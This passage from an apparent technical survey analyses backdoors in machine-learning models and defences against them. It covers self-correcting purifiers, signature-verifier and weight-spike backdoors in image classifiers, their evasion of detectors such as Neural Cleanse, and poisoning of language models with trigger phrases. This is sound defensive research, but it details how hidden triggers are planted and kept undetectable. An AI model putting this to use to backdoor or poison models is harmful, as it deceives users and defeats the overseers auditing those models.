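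The example relies on the errors being in random places, but Snoogle can choose where to put them. If the program's answer is 1 too high whenever the first number is 7, it is wrong on only one input in $n$, but practically every attempt to compute $7 + y$ starts with $P(7,+,u)$ and is off by one.

To withstand deliberate errors, every query must be a uniformly random input when looked at on its own. This is easy to arrange for a program $F$ that multiplies by a fixed number modulo $n$, because

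$$F(x) = F(x+u) - F(u),$$

and both $x+u$ and $u$ are uniformly random whatever $x$ is. If $F$ is wrong on 15% of inputs, each attempt fails at most 30% of the time, wherever the errors are. A majority vote over 101 attempts then fails less than once in 5,000 times.

### What counts as a clean answer

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, as any malicious way of choosing among the many models that reach a given accuracy on a task. This covers models that respond to triggering inputs, and also models that favour a secret list of people, even if those people never edit their applications.

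The defence is to replace Snoogle's choice with one that Snoogle cannot influence. For each task, the defender fixes a distribution of canonical models, for example the clean models that the bank would get by training honestly itself. A mitigator is an efficient algorithm that can query the suspect model and draw labelled examples of the task. It is secure if, for every suspect model with error at most $\varepsilon_0$, two conditions hold:

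- The mitigator's output has almost the same distribution as a canonical model.
- The output has error at most $\varepsilon_1$, except with negligible probability.

If the bank would trust a canonical model, it can therefore trust the mitigator's output. The reasoning resembles that behind differential privacy, where people can safely share their data because the published result would have been almost the same without it. But a canonical model may still have ordinary adversarial examples.

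A global mitigator returns a whole clean model. A local mitigator takes one input and returns only the clean answer for that input, which can take much less computation.

The guarantee requires that the suspect model is accurate enough, and that the true labels follow the assumed pattern and the inputs have the assumed distribution. The bank can check the model's accuracy by testing it on fresh labelled examples. If the model gets all $N$ examples right, the bank can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most about $3/N$. The bank generally has to trust the assumptions about the labels and inputs, though in some cases it might be able to test the label pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues cite such a test for linear labels.

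### Labels with a few large Fourier coefficients

The global mitigator works on inputs of $n$ uniformly random bits, written as $+1$ and $-1$. For a set $S$ of positions, let $\chi_S(x)$ be the product of the bits in those positions. Any function of the bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of these products:

$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x), \qquad \hat f(S) = \mathbb E\bigl[f(x)\,\chi_S(x)\bigr].$$

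The weights $\hat f(S)$ are the Fourier coefficients of $f$. If $f$ only takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, their squares add up to 1. A function is $\tau$-heavy if every coefficient is either zero or at least $\tau$ in absolute value. For example, the majority vote of three bits equals

$$\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3,$$

so it is $\tfrac12$-heavy.

Suppose the true labels are close to a $\tau$-heavy function $h$. The mitigator works in three steps:

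1. Query the suspect model to list the sets $S$ with large coefficients. The list includes every coefficient of size at least $2\tau/3$ and none below $\tau/2$.
2. Discard the suspect model and estimate each listed coefficient from the bank's own labelled examples, by averaging the label times $\chi_S(x)$.
3. Return the weighted sum of the listed products, or its sign if the task requires a yes or no.

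There are $2^n$ sets, so the mitigator can't check them one by one. It uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which can be understood as a search through groups of sets. Take all the sets that contain the same positions $T$ among the first $k$ bits. The sum of their squared coefficients is

$$\sum_{S \cap \{1,\dots,k\} = T} \hat f(S)^2 = \mathbb E\bigl[f(u,z)\,f(v,z)\,\chi_T(u)\,\chi_T(v)\bigr],$$

where $u$ and $v$ are independent random choices of the first $k$ bits and $z$ is a random choice of the rest. The algorithm estimates this average with queries, drops the group if the result is too small to include a large coefficient, and otherwise splits the group on the next bit. Because the squares add up to at most 1, only about $4/\tau^2$ groups survive at any stage.

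The search needs pairs of inputs that share all the bits in $z$, and random examples almost never include such pairs. Access to the suspect model helps because the bank can choose such pairs and query the model on them, even though it doesn't trust the model. Each query on its own is still a uniformly random input, so Snoogle can't control the averages by corrupting the model at a few chosen inputs.

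The mitigator is secure because the list doesn't depend on which accurate model Snoogle supplied. If the model is close enough to $h$, each of its coefficients is within $\tau/3$ of the corresponding coefficient of $h$. Coefficients of size at least $\tau$ in $h$ then have size at least $2\tau/3$ in the model, and those that are zero in $h$ have size at most $\tau/3$. The list is therefore exactly the set of non-zero coefficients of $h$, except with negligible probability, and the rest of the output comes from the bank's own data.

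### How accurate the Boolean model must be

For yes-or-no labels, the theorem requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most a fraction $(\tau/12)^2$ of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues apply it to Boolean functions of degree $\log_2 n$, whose non-zero coefficients all belong to sets of at most $\log_2 n$ positions. These include decision trees of that depth and juntas, which are rules that depend on only a few of the bits. Such functions are $2/n$-heavy. With $n = 1024$, the tolerated error is

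$$\left(\frac{1}{12 \cdot 512}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{37{,}748{,}736},$$

or about one mistake in 38 million. The true labels may also depart from the pattern only that rarely. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the accuracy check as cheap, but here the bank would need about 113 million labelled examples without a single mistake.

Much of this cost comes from a detour in the proof through squared errors. For a suspect model $\tilde f$ that only answers $+1$ or $-1$, a direct bound is

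$$\bigl|\hat{\tilde f}(S) - \hat h(S)\bigr| = \bigl|\mathbb E[(\tilde f - h)\,\chi_S]\bigr| \le 2\Pr[\tilde f \ne h] \le 4\varepsilon_0.$$

The last step holds because $\tilde f$ and $h$ each disagree with the labels on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of inputs. The proof only needs this difference to be at most $\tau/3$, so $\varepsilon_0 = \tau/12$ is enough. With $n = 1024$, the model can then be wrong on at most one in 6,144 inputs, and the check takes about 18,000 examples.

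For models that can return any real number, the squared error apparently has to be below $\tau^2$. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which the true labels have two coefficients of size $\tau$, and two suspect models each omit a different one. Both models have a squared error of $\tau^2$, but the search returns a different list for each, so Snoogle could influence the result by choosing between them.

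Retraining is much harder in this setting. A trainer with only random examples who knows that the label depends on ten of 1,024 bits could try every set of ten, but there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ such sets. Linial, Mansour and Nisan's low-degree algorithm takes time of order $n^{\log n}$, which is about $10^{30}$ here. Computer scientists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn juntas of this size from random examples.

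The mitigator runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial is large. A simple version of the search needs on the order of $1/\tau^4$ (70 billion) pairs of queries for each of the 1,024 bits, though faster versions exist.

Estimating the coefficients also takes labelled data. For a final error of 1%, the theorem's formula gives about 26 million examples multiplied by a security parameter and a constant. A bank that knew the function was a junta would need far fewer. It could use the list to identify the ten relevant bits, then use about ten thousand examples to fill in a table with an answer for each of the 1,024 combinations of those bits.

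### Linear labels and two points on a line

The local mitigators predict numbers, such as credit scores. The simplest one assumes that the true labels are close to an affine function $h$, which is a weighted sum of an input's coordinates plus a constant. The inputs are drawn uniformly at random from a convex region (one that contains the line segment between any two of its points) inside a ball of radius 1.

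Even for a function without a constant term, the method from the modular example, which computes $h(x^*) = h(u) + h(x^*-u)$ for a random point $u$, fails here because ordinary subtraction doesn't wrap around. The distribution of $x^*-u$ depends on $x^*$, so Snoogle may have corrupted the model where $x^*-u$ tends to fall, and $x^*-u$ may not even be a valid input. If the region is the whole ball in 100 dimensions and $x^*$ is on its surface, $x^*-u$ lies inside the ball with probability less than one in a million.

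Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a line through $x^*$:

1. Draw a uniformly random point $x$ from the region.
2. Draw the line segment from $x^*$ through $x$ to the edge of the region, and call its length $t$.
3. Choose a second point $x'$ on this segment at distance $r' = t\,U^{1/n}$ from $x^*$, where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies far from $x^*$, so choosing $x'$ uniformly along the segment would place it near $x^*$ too often. For example, if $x^*$ is the centre of a ball in 100 dimensions, a point chosen uniformly along a radius is in the inner half of that radius 50% of the time, but a uniformly random point of the ball is that close to the centre with probability $2^{-100}$. The exponent $1/n$ corrects for this, so that $x'$ is uniformly random over the region, like $x$. If Snoogle has corrupted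 only a small fraction of the region, both points are therefore very likely to fall outside the corrupted part.

Along the segment, $h$ is a straight line, and two points determine where it starts. If $r$ is the distance from $x^*$ to $x$, the estimate is

$$g = \frac{r\,\tilde f(x') - r'\,\tilde f(x)}{r-r'}.$$

The mitigator repeats this with new points, discards pairs that are too close together, and returns the median of the remaining estimates. The median is reliable even if Snoogle's corrupted inputs make some estimates arbitrarily large.

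With $s = 20$, the algorithm draws 6,400 pairs, which takes 12,800 queries, and the answer falls outside the tolerance with probability below $10^{-8}$. The number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, and the mitigator itself uses no labelled examples.

### The price of extrapolating

Both random points usually lie close to the far end of the segment. With $n = 100$ and a segment of length 1, they might be at distances 0.99 and 0.98 from $x^*$. Extrapolating linearly from these points back to $x^*$ magnifies any error in the model's answers about a hundredfold, and more if the points are closer together.

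The theorem therefore guarantees an answer within $\delta$ of $h(x^*)$ only when the model is accurate to $\delta/(20n)$ on at least 99% of inputs. For $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this tolerance is 0.00005. The true labels must also be within 0.00005 of an affine function on 99% of inputs, and few real tasks have labels this close to linear.

Retraining is easy in comparison. An affine function of 100 variables has 101 unknown numbers. With 1,000 labelled examples, ordinary least squares predicts the value at any point of the ball with a typical error of at most about a third of the noise in the labels, if that noise is independent. It would therefore still work with noise of 0.1, about two thousand times what the mitigator tolerates. Even checking that the suspect model is accurate on 99% of inputs takes about 300 labelled examples, so the bank might as well train its own model.

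The mitigator saves more data as the number of variables grows. With a million variables, retraining takes more than a million labelled examples, while the mitigator needs no more queries or test examples than before. But the suspect model would then have to be accurate to within 0.000000005.

### Snoogle's control within the tolerance

The linear mitigator keeps each answer within $\delta$ of the canonical one, but Snoogle can choose where in that range the answer falls. If the bank approves applicants who score above 0.7 and the canonical score is 0.69, Snoogle can still get the loan approved when $\delta = 0.1$.

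Random rounding limits this control. The bank chooses an offset uniformly between zero and some step size, adds it to the score, and rounds down to a multiple of the step. Two scores that differ by at most $\delta$ round to different values with probability at most $\delta$ divided by the step. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a step of 0.1, Snoogle can change the distribution of the rounded score by at most 10%. The answer may be off by up to 0.11. With 100 variables, the suspect model has to be accurate to 0.000005.

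Goldwasser and colleagues also give an unbiased version, whose average answer is exactly $h(x^*)$. It assumes that the true labels equal an affine function plus small random noise that is symmetric about zero. In each attempt it uses the true label at $x$ and the suspect model's answer at $x'$, which gives

$$g = h(x^*) + (\text{bias from the model's error at } x') + (\text{symmetric noise}).$$

The bank can't measure the model's error at $x'$, because it has no true label there. But $x$ and $x'$ are interchangeable, so the error at $x$, scaled appropriately, gives a bias with the same distribution. The mitigator measures this bias in a separate attempt and subtracts it. The difference between two independent quantities with the same distribution is symmetric about zero, so the corrected estimates are symmetric about $h(x^*)$.

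The mitigator combines the estimates by splitting them into batches, taking the median of each batch and averaging the medians. The reverse procedure, which takes the median of batch averages, is more common. It fails if a third of the estimates are arbitrarily wrong, because more than half of the batches would then contain a bad estimate if each batch has two or more, and one bad estimate can make a batch's average arbitrarily wrong.

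Snoogle can still affect how much the answers vary, but it can't raise a particular customer's score on average. This matters most when the bank adds up many scores, since small biases would otherwise accumulate.

However, the proven bounds are too weak for practical use. Under the paper's concentration bound, a single application needs almost 50 million labelled examples to keep an answer within $\delta$ with 99% confidence. The paper also claims that for large enough $n$, the error grows only from $\delta/n$ to $\delta/n^{1/10}$ with about $\sqrt n\,\ln n$ examples, but by its own formula, $n$ must exceed about $10^{51}$ variables. The method may work much better than the proof guarantees, but the paper contains no experiments.

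### Polynomial labels

The same approach works if the labels are close to a polynomial of degree $d$, which may include products of up to $d$ variables. Along a line through $x^*$, this becomes a polynomial in one variable, the distance from $x^*$, and $d+1$ points determine it. The mitigator draws $d+1$ points on the line, each uniformly random over the region, fits the polynomial and evaluates it at $x^*$. As before, it returns the median over many attempts.

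An earlier method by Arora, Bhattacharyya and others corrects polynomials under any distribution of inputs, but it assumes that the suspect function is nearly right at every point, which rules out backdoors. The 2024 mitigator only requires the model to be accurate on all but a fraction $1/(20d)$ of inputs.

Extrapolation now magnifies errors much more. Goldwasser and colleagues summarise the growth as $O(nd^2)^d$. For cubic polynomials in 100 variables, this is

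$$(100 \cdot 3^2)^3 \approx 7 \times 10^8$$

if one ignores the constants. With the constants, the algorithm requires the model's error to be smaller than the final tolerance by a factor of

$$4\,(80nd^2)^d \approx 1.5 \times 10^{15}.$$

For a final tolerance of 0.1, the model's error would have to be below $10^{-16}$, which is about the limit of ordinary double-precision arithmetic for numbers near 1. This bound is pessimistic. With typical gaps between the four points, errors would grow by a factor closer to $10^7$, but the model would still have to be accurate to about $10^{-8}$.

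Retraining takes more labelled data here than in the linear case. A cubic polynomial in 100 variables has 176,851 coefficients, so fitting it from scratch without further assumptions takes at least that many labelled examples. The mitigator needs about 15,000 queries per answer for a failure probability of $10^{-8}$, plus about 180 examples to check the model's accuracy. If a nearly exact model of a nearly cubic task existed, cleaning it would take far less data than retraining. For ordinary models and noisy labels, the bank would still have to retrain.

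Some growth in the error is unavoidable for any mitigator that must recover the true value from queries alone. Take an even degree $d$ and compare the polynomial that is zero everywhere with

$$h_1(x) = \bigl(1 - \|x\|^2\bigr)^{d/2}.$$

At the centre of the ball, $h_1$ equals 1. But almost all of the ball's volume is near the surface, and $h_1$ is below $n^{-d/4}$ on all but a fraction $e^{-\sqrt n/2}$ of the ball. A suspect model that always answers zero is therefore an accurate model of both polynomials, and no queries to it can reveal which one is right at the centre. The error must therefore grow by a factor of at least about $n^{d/4}$. The growth factor in the theorem is far larger, so a better algorithm may exist.

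### Finding such patterns in real data

Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence and give no example from images or language. They ask whether broader families of tasks that are common in real data have the structure self-correction requires.

For each photograph the purifier wants to classify, such structure would have to provide other images whose correct labels together determine the photograph's label. Each of those images would also have to look like a random draw from the photographs on which the bank tested the model, because the test didn't measure the model's accuracy on anything else. Splitting a photograph into random-looking pieces fails because the pieces are noise and don't resemble the test photographs. Slightly altered copies of the photograph, or paraphrases of a text, keep the label but stay close to the original, where Snoogle may have corrupted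 the model.

The linear mitigator may not work on the features a neural network computes, even though the labels are often close to a linear function of them. If Snoogle supplied the network, it also supplied the features, and two inputs that should have different labels might have the same features. The bank would also need to know how the features are distributed and be able to produce inputs with the features it wanted.

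Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest using information about the suspect model beyond its answers. A purifier with access to the architecture or weights might be able to exploit more sophisticated relations between inputs.

Later research has automated the search for relations between a function's values. Goldwasser is also a co-author of work by Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, which introduces a tool called Bitween. The tool evaluates a function at random but related points, such as $x+r$ and $r$, and uses regression to look for an equation that connects the values. It then tries to verify the equation formally. One of its discoveries concerns the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which many neural networks use:

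$$\sigma(x) = \frac{\sigma(x+r)\,\bigl(\sigma(r)-1\bigr)}{2\,\sigma(x+r)\,\sigma(r) - \sigma(x+r) - \sigma(r)}.$$

Bitween found this relation from 15 random samples, and Erata and colleagues believe it is the first of its kind known for the sigmoid. With a fixed set of query points, Bitween found relations for 43 of 80 scientific and machine learning functions. It found them for 64 when a language model could propose other query points.

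These functions have known formulas, and a relation for the sigmoid doesn't provide one for a network built from sigmoids. A relation alone also doesn't make a mitigator secure. If $x$ has to stay within a bounded interval, $x+r$ is not uniformly random over that interval, which is the same problem that makes naive splitting fail for linear labels. For a task such as recognising faces, nobody can write down the correct function, so a tool like this would have to learn the relation from labelled examples or from the answers of a model that the bank doesn't trust.

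## How close practical attacks come to the theoretical constructions

The self-correcting purifiers work only on nearly exact models of tasks with a simple pattern, so they can't clean an ordinary image classifier. How much this matters depends on which backdoors people can plant in such a classifier. The cosine classifier of Collins and colleagues and the embedding network of Bogdanov and colleagues follow their proofs closely, but both keep a random, untrained first layer. Three other groups have tried to adapt the cryptographic constructions to networks that developers use.

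### A signature verifier beside the classifier

Ngo and colleagues took the most direct approach, running a signature-checking program alongside ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They tested it on the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs in ImageNet. The classifier correctly labelled 80.11% of ImageNet photographs when they had no signature or a misplaced one, but only 1.03% when they had a valid one.

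The experiments used 512-bit Ed25519 signatures and also Dilithium2, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A Dilithium2 signature has 19,360 bits, too many for a CIFAR-10 image but not for an ImageNet image scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values.

The guarantee comes from the 2022 theorem for signature backdoors, so it covers only auditors who query the model. The honest baseline is the same classifier without the verifier. The proof holds for any classifier weights, so the guarantee covers any pretrained network.

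The theorem covers only the model's answers, though, not how long they take. Extracting a Dilithium2 signature and its message took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18. The program has to look for a signature in every image, so a bank that can only query the model might still find its slowness suspicious. Ngo and colleagues suggest faster ways of decoding, which would make the delay less noticeable.

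They tested no detectors or purifiers. They do prove that a watermark built the same way survives any change to the classifier's weights, but the proof assumes that the defender leaves the verifier intact.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosts a web simulator for experimenting with such backdoors. *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy, Bros and Coudron, 2024) describes planting a backdoor in the simulator either by extending the network to verify signatures or by making a small change to the source code. Users can then try to defend the network.

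### The missing baseline

White-box undetectability is harder to extend to real networks. It requires backdoored models to be indistinguishable from honest ones even to someone who can see the weights. For random features, the honest distribution is known because the trainer draws the weights from a Gaussian. The weights of a pretrained network depend on its data, its initial weights and thousands of training steps, and nobody has a formula for their distribution.

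The 2022 definition still applies to such a network, since the honest distribution is whatever *Train* produces. The proof fails, however, because its reduction uses a hard problem's Gaussian vectors as the weights of random features and has no way to turn them into the weights of a trained network.

Kalavasis and colleagues avoided this by having honest sellers obfuscate their models too, and Bogdanov and colleagues avoided it by freezing a random layer. In 2026, two papers tried to use neither method. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* replaces the unknown distribution with an artificial one and proves a theorem about it. Eggen and colleagues keep the natural distribution but offer a conjecture instead of a proof.

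### A spike hidden under added noise

An image classifier usually consists of an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features, and one or more final layers, which turn the features into a score for each class. The attack in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, which the paper calls Sparse Backdoor, leaves the encoder alone and changes some of the weight vectors in the final layers. Each vector $w_j$ that it changes becomes

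$$\tilde w_j = w_j + \eta_j + \xi_j s.$$

Here $\eta_j$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every coordinate, $s$ is a secret direction of length 1, and $\xi_j$ is a random number with variance $\sigma^2$. The activation is a pattern that changes each colour value by at most 24 out of 255 levels and pushes the encoder's features along $s$. This raises the score of any class whose $\xi_j$ is positive, and Snoogle gives the largest $\xi_j$ to the class it wants. Since the pattern is the same for every picture, anyone who sees one picture before and after activation can copy it.

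The clean reference is the same network with the noise but without the term $\xi_j s$. If the top score leads the others by a wide enough margin, the noise can't change the answer, so the reference has no backdoor that the original lacks. In tests, the two gave the same answer on 97.17% to 99.97% of images.

An auditor who knows the original weights can subtract them and divide by $\tau$. The result for each changed vector is then a sample from either

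$$\mathcal N(0, I) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathcal N(0, I + \theta\, s s^\top), \qquad \theta = \sigma^2/\tau^2.$$

Telling these backdoored networks from clean ones is the same sparse principal component problem that the 2022 ReLU backdoor relies on. If that problem is hard, any efficient auditor's advantage over guessing goes to zero as the layers get wider, though it may not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

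The undetectability claim is a theorem, but it depends on the hardness assumption and applies only to the artificial reference distribution. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce this distribution. An auditor could therefore still reject the network for its noise.

The experiments used the CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs) datasets. The networks were a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives averages over ten runs. Attack success is the share of activated images that the network puts in Snoogle's chosen class.

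| Dataset | Network | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | Small network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
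| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | Small network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

For the last column, the defender retrained the final layers for 20 epochs on a few hundred clean images, about 1% of the training set's size. Accuracy recovered within an epoch or so, even where the backdoor survived, so a bank that checked only accuracy would miss a surviving backdoor.

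### Detectors that failed, and simpler ones that might not

The paper tested three published detectors, which reconstruct possible triggers and flag a network if a trigger looks suspicious. Neural Cleanse searches for small changes to the image, FeatureRE looks at the network's internal features, and UNICORN does both. Each was run on ten backdoored networks and ten clean references per configuration. The difference between the share of backdoored networks flagged and the share of clean references flagged averaged 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN.

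That is about as bad as guessing, since flipping a coin for each network would produce an average gap of 0.18 with samples this small. UNICORN had the best results. In one configuration it flagged nine of ten backdoored networks, but also four of the ten reference networks.

However, simpler tests look much more promising because the experiments are well outside the range where the hardness assumption applies. The theorem requires $\theta$ to be much smaller than

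$$k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{m}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ is the number of non-zero coordinates in the secret direction, and $m$ is the number of weight vectors changed. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with $d = 512$, $k = 22$ and $m = 10$, this is about 17. The paper reports that $\theta/k$ for ResNet-18 ranged from 419 to 1,164, so $\theta$ was between about 9,200 and 25,600.

An auditor who has the original weights can detect a spike this strong just by measuring how far each vector has moved. In units of $\tau$, noise alone gives the ten differences a total squared length of about 5,120, with a standard deviation of about 100, while the spike raises the average to at least 97,000. The proof allows auditors to know the original weights, and a bank would have them if Snoogle had started from a public model.

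The paper argues that its parameters are compatible with the theorem because $\theta/k$ showed no systematic increase with $d$. But the theorem requires $\theta$ to become small relative to the threshold, and a comparison of three different architectures can't establish such a trend. To reach even the threshold with the same noise, Snoogle would have to make the spike at least 23 times weaker. It would then need a stronger activation or much more noise, and the paper doesn't report how well the attack would work with these changes.

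A bank without the original weights could look for the backdoor by measuring accuracy. If the backdoor were undetectable, backdoored networks and clean references would be almost equally accurate, but on CIFAR-10 the ResNet-18 references averaged 86.8% (standard deviation 0.6 points) and the backdoored networks 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3 points). If accuracy is normally distributed in both groups, rejecting every network below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored ones and fewer than 1% of the references. The bank would need to know what accuracy to expect, which it might if the architecture and dataset were standard. Snoogle could fine-tune the network before delivery to recover the lost accuracy, but the theorem would no longer apply to its weights.

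This test would work less well for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The spike was just as far out of range for this model, with $\theta/k$ between 337 and 660 across the three datasets.

The secret direction is also less random than in the theorem. In the experiments, the attack first finds an activation that strongly shifts the encoder's features, then derives $s$ from the main directions of that shift. The paper argues that $s$ is sparse after a suitable rotation and that sparse principal component analysis is equally hard in any rotated coordinates. But rotating back cancels out the random choice of coordinates. An auditor could run the same search on the delivered encoder and check the final layer along the directions it finds. According to the paper, different starting points should lead to different directions, but it includes no measurement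 of how much they differ.

Another gap arises at the final layer, where Snoogle matches the numbers $\xi_j$ to particular classes to strengthen the attack. The reduction can't simulate this because it doesn't have access to those numbers. The paper argues plausibly that their order is useless without $s$, but the reduction doesn't prove it.

### A direction the network already has

Eggen and colleagues observe that any network that distinguishes deer from horses must have an internal direction that separates them. Their attack amplifies such a direction instead of adding a random one. Snoogle inserts an extra layer just before the output, trains the network, and finds the direction in that layer that best separates the source class from the target class. It keeps only that direction's largest entries, stretches the layer's weights along the resulting direction, and merges the layer into the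 output layer, so the finished network has the architecture the bank ordered. A smooth pattern activates the backdoor by pushing pictures of the source class along the amplified direction.

Detecting this backdoor means deciding whether the weights come from the unknown distribution that training produces or from one with extra variance along the secret direction. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can do this for suitable settings. They argue that trained networks already have many directions with unusually high variance, so a detector would raise too many false alarms. That may be true, but no reduction to a hard problem supports the conjecture, and they acknowledge not knowing which strengths $\theta$ are safe. The conjecture also applies only to auditors who can't train clean networks for comparison.

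The secret is easier to guess than in the 2022 constructions, since ten classes give only 90 ordered pairs of source and target. Eggen and colleagues accept that a strong auditor could also estimate the direction from labelled images, but they rely on the test being hard even for someone who knows $\theta$ and the direction.

The experiments used ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three medical datasets of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples. Averaged over 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, the activation worked on 93% of source images in the backdoored networks and 53% in the clean networks, where it was an ordinary adversarial example. Planting the backdoor therefore added about 40 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from four points for making the transformer classify cars as trucks to 89 points for one pair of blood cell types.

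The transformers lost at most three points of accuracy, but ResNet-18 lost up to nine. Weaker spikes might avoid much of that loss. In a test on blood cells with ResNet-18, reducing $\theta$ from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered attack success only from 97% to 88%, and accuracy stayed at 98.2%. At 0.01, success fell to 24%, barely above the clean network's 19%. At 1.0, success reached 100%, but accuracy dropped to 81%.

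### What the purifiers removed

Eggen and colleagues tested several purifiers on their backdoor, including pruning weights, clipping large weights and adding noise to the weights. They allowed each method to reduce accuracy by about five points. They conclude that none of these methods neutralised the backdoor without making the network unusable. The table shows attack success for some of the combinations, and the success of the same activation on a clean network.

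| Network | Source and target | Clean network | Backdoored | Pruned | Clipped | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 85% |
| ResNet-18 | Erythroblast to basophil | 49% | 90% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| ResNet-18 | Lymphocytes to debris | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% | 68% |
| Vision transformer | Basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 75% | 92% | 93% |
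| Vision transformer | Lymphocyte to monocyte | 25% | 98% | 44% | 78% | 71% |
| Vision transformer | Basal cell carcinoma to melanoma | 88% | 99% | 99% | 81% | 74% |

A purifier is only meant to remove what Snoogle added, so it can't be expected to push attack success below the level of a clean network. By that standard, some of the results are better than the conclusion suggests. Clipping reduced the success rate of the erythroblast attack from 90% to 54%, close to the 49% on the clean network, and that of the attack on lymphocytes from 88% to 35%, compared with 27% on the clean network. In other cases, purification did almost nothing, and pruning sometimes made the attack more successful. A proper comparison would also need clean networks put through the same purifiers, because pruning or clipping may change their vulnerability too.

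Eggen and colleagues report that the backdoor also kept a high success rate through five epochs of fine-tuning, though they note that enough fine-tuning would amount to retraining. Neural Cleanse failed to identify the target class in any of the 16 combinations. SmoothInv, which reconstructs a trigger from noisy copies of one image, found equally convincing triggers for classes the backdoor did not target.

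The attacks in both 2026 papers leave the encoder as honest training produced it, so a bank could discard the final layers and train new ones on its own labelled images. Neither paper tried this, although it seems the most obvious purifier for these attacks. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the final layer has only 5,120 weights and ten constants. Training it from scratch would take about as much work as the fine-tuning that left 40.3% attack success, and would erase every weight that Snoogle had changed. Accuracy would depend on how much labelled data the bank had, though a good encoder usually makes new final layers easy to train. The old activation might still work occasionally, as it does on clean networks.

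Snoogle could respond by also planting something in the encoder, but neither paper offers a proof or conjecture for such an attack. Neither tests cleaning the inputs by smoothing, rounding or compression. Sparse Backdoor's activation can change a colour value by up to 24 levels. For Eggen and colleagues' attack, the limit is about 15 levels with ResNet-18 and 60 with the vision transformer. Removing the lowest bits would therefore probably not be enough. The activations are also trained to work on many pictures, so they may tolerate more noise than a digital signature.

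### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

An attacker who can't change a model's weights can still add bad examples to its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of such poisoning during pretraining. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

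The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents were enough even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeable gibberish, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

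They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

Data-poisoning backdoors are easier to plant than cryptographic ones, but there is no proof that they are undetectable. The natural baseline is a model from the same training run without the poisoned documents, and there is no known reason why the backdoored model should be hard to distinguish from it. Kaneko showed that a defender with enough representative examples could also learn the trigger rule.

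Poisoned backdoors can also be imprecise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers in the backdoored language models it tested. Souly and colleagues' triggers were more precise, since similar-looking phrases generally did not set off their backdoors, but neither set of backdoors had the protection of a digital signature.

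Continued training on clean text weakened the poisoned backdoors slowly. Souly and colleagues tested this by training a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had learned to switch from English to German after a trigger for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor worked almost perfectly at first in every case, but how fast it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

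### Recovering the trigger

A model that learns a backdoor from examples may also memorise them. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in 2026, is designed to exploit this. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the suspect model to reproduce memorised training examples and looks for recurring strings. It then ranks these by how they affect the model's outputs and its attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate words to each other. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour and doesn't retrain the model.

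In a test on six models backdoored to write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of them. It has no formal guarantee and mainly targets fixed trigger phrases.

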